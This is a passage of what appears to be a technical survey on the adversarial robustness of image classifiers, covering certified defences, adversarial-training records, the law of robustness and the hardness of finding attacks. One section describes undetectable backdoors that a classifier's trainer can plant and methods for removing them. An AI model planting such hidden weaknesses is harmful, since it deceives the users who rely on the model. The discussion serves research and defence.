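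Pal and colleagues compared this method with smoothing on MNIST digits scaled to length 1. Smoothing's guaranteed accuracy fell below 10%, the level of random guessing, at changes of about length 0.06. They then attacked the smoothed classifier using only changes that their own method certifies as harmless. The smoothed classifier's actual accuracy fell below 10% at about length 0.4, while their classifier still classified many digits correctly.

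The choice of attacks favours the new classifier, and the paper also reports changes that smoothing withstands but the new classifier does not. Smoothing can be applied to the new classifier to combine the two kinds of guarantee. The method assumes that the training images are clean and lie exactly on the subspaces, which is not true of photographs.

Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) used boxes to defend against attackers who change a few of an image's values by any amount. Each box belongs to a class and gives every value a permitted range. The distance from an image to a box is the number of values outside their range, and the image gets the label of the nearest box. Changing one value alters each distance by at most 1, so an image that is 3 from the nearest "dark" box and 41 from the nearest "light" box keeps its label under any 18 changes. Pal and colleagues reported better guarantees than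 earlier methods on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

The impossibility theorems permit both methods because the guarantees apply only to images near the training data.

### Adversarial training and its record

Adversarial training comes with no guarantee, but it gives the best results against known attacks. Researchers usually compare networks on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per value, using AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists accuracies under attack from 43.2% for a fast training method published in 2020 to 70.7% for a network from 2023. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website that reproduces a leaderboard, has a top entry of 71.1%. That network labels 93.3% of unaltered images correctly, and its training included 50 million synthetic images.

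*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) measured how robustness grows with network size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images. Its best network reached about 74%. The fitted curves level off near 90%, and approaching that level by scaling alone would take an impractical amount of computation.

The study also showed people the attacked images that had fooled its best network. It estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because some of the attacks had changed what the image depicted. The benchmark still counts the original label as correct for these images. Part of the remaining error therefore comes from how the benchmark defines error, since a network that recognises the new content has made no mistake under the error-region definition.

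MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, later raised the CIFAR-10 record to about 75%. On ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4/255, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 62.1% for a network using the same method. This network labels 78.8% of unaltered images correctly.

None of the theorems explains why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has stalled near 75% for perturbations of size 8/255. Theorem 1 and the cube theorem give no useful limit at this size, and even the estimate of intrinsic robustness that accounts for label uncertainty, 82%, is above the record.

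Theorem 3 does not prevent a network from doing much better than 62% on ImageNet photographs. By the theorem, a change of Euclidean length 6.3 is enough to relabel 99% of any interesting class, and shifting all values of a 224 by 224 colour image by 4/255 is a change of almost that length, 6.1. But the change that the theorem guarantees may alter some values by much more than 4/255, and the class it describes consists mostly of images of static.

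### How many parameters robustness needs

Another kind of theorem sets a minimum size for the network. Bubeck and Sellke's "law of robustness" (2021) shows that if a function fits noisy training data more closely than the noise should allow, it will change sharply between nearby inputs unless it has many more parameters than there are training examples.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, extended the law to classifiers, whose answers jump from one label to another. They measure robustness by S, the average distance from an example to the classifier's boundary. Suppose there are m training examples with N values each, and a family of classifiers with P parameters, where P is at least m. If a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest true error in the family, then with high probability

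S < constant × √(P/(mN)),

except that the bound never falls below roughly 1/√N. Distances here are on a scale where a typical example has a length of about 1.

The proof assumes that concentration of measure holds for the examples. One fixed classifier with a large S then has a chance of only roughly exp(−mNS²), ignoring constants, of matching the random errors in the training labels. A family with P parameters contains about exp(P) distinguishable classifiers, so one of them can be expected to match only if P is at least about mNS², which means S can be at most about √(P/(mN)).

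A classifier that fits the noise with about as many parameters as examples has an average margin of only about 1/√N. Keeping the margin from shrinking as N grows takes about mN parameters, or 154 million for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and 193 billion for the 1.28 million of ImageNet.

von Berg and colleagues point out that N can be replaced by the number of directions in which the data actually vary, if the examples lie on a suitable surface. With 30 directions, the figures fall to 1.5 million and 38 million, which ordinary networks already exceed. Their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 support the general trend: wider networks had larger margins and better test accuracy.

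The law gives a minimum size for robustness, but a network that exceeds it can still be fragile. The law does not apply to a network that does not fit the noisy labels, so a small network that makes some training errors could be robust.

### When an attack exists but is hard to find

The impossibility theorems show that a nearby image with another label exists, but an attacker also has to find it. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) treats existence and findability as separate questions, because a classifier may have many nearby errors that a given attack cannot find. Shafahi and colleagues mention computational difficulty as a possible practical defence for the same reason.

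Finding an adversarial example is hard in the worst case. For a classifier based on a polynomial, computing the polynomial's highest and lowest values within a given distance of an input is NP-hard. But against trained networks, attacks that follow the direction in which the output changes fastest usually succeed, and for many random networks, a single step is provably enough.

#### Hidden weaknesses

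Computational difficulty can also favour the attacker. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, describe a 2022 result by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues on backdoors. Whoever trains a classifier can deliberately plant a weakness that lets a tiny change to any input control the answer. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can reveal the backdoor. The classifier may then seem to the user to resist every attack, even though someone who knows the secret can fool it.

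In some cases, a user can remove a backdoor without finding it. A 2025 method by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues runs the classifier on several related inputs and combines the answers. This works if the original classifier was, for example, a linear function or a low-degree polynomial. A more recent method, testable sanitisation, takes a classifier that supposedly has few examples near its boundary and either rejects it or returns a similar one that has this property. The method works for any data distribution, but the distance at which it guarantees robustness is smaller by a factor of √N.

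#### Learning a robust classifier

Finding a robust classifier may also be hard. Tramèr cites work by Garg and colleagues and by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues that constructs artificial distributions where learning one is computationally hard under standard cryptographic assumptions. The reduction from detectors to classifiers does not show that detectors are also hard to learn, because the classifier it produces is inefficient.

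Lange and colleagues proved a positive result for Gaussian data. They consider classifiers for which the share of examples within distance r of the boundary is at most Kr, for every r. For a flat boundary through the centre, K is about 0.8. Their algorithm finds a classifier whose error is at most ε above the best in this group. For a chosen r, the share of examples within r of that classifier's boundary is at most a constant times Kr.

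Earlier algorithms could match the accuracy by fitting a polynomial to the labels, but the result was not always robust. Checking the polynomial's range around every example would be intractable. Lange and colleagues instead give the polynomial an extra input that represents distance, and require the polynomial to change at least as fast with this input as with the image. Setting the extra input to r and −r gives approximate upper and lower bounds on the polynomial's values within distance r of an example, and the algorithm keeps these bounds close together.

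The result is consistent with the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that if two labels are equally common, every classifier has at least 8% of examples within 0.1 of its boundary and 68% within 1. The algorithm can get within a constant factor of such limits, but it cannot make most examples safe at a distance that grows with N.

When Kr is at most about ε, the running time is N raised to a power of about K²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. This nearly matches a known lower bound for statistical-query algorithms that only have to be accurate, so robustness adds little to the running time in this setting. Zhao's example of a problem where accuracy is easy and robustness is hard must therefore depend on a different kind of data or classifier. The algorithm is still far from practical: for K = 1, ε = 0.1 and images the size of CIFAR-10's, the formula gives about 3,072^100 steps.
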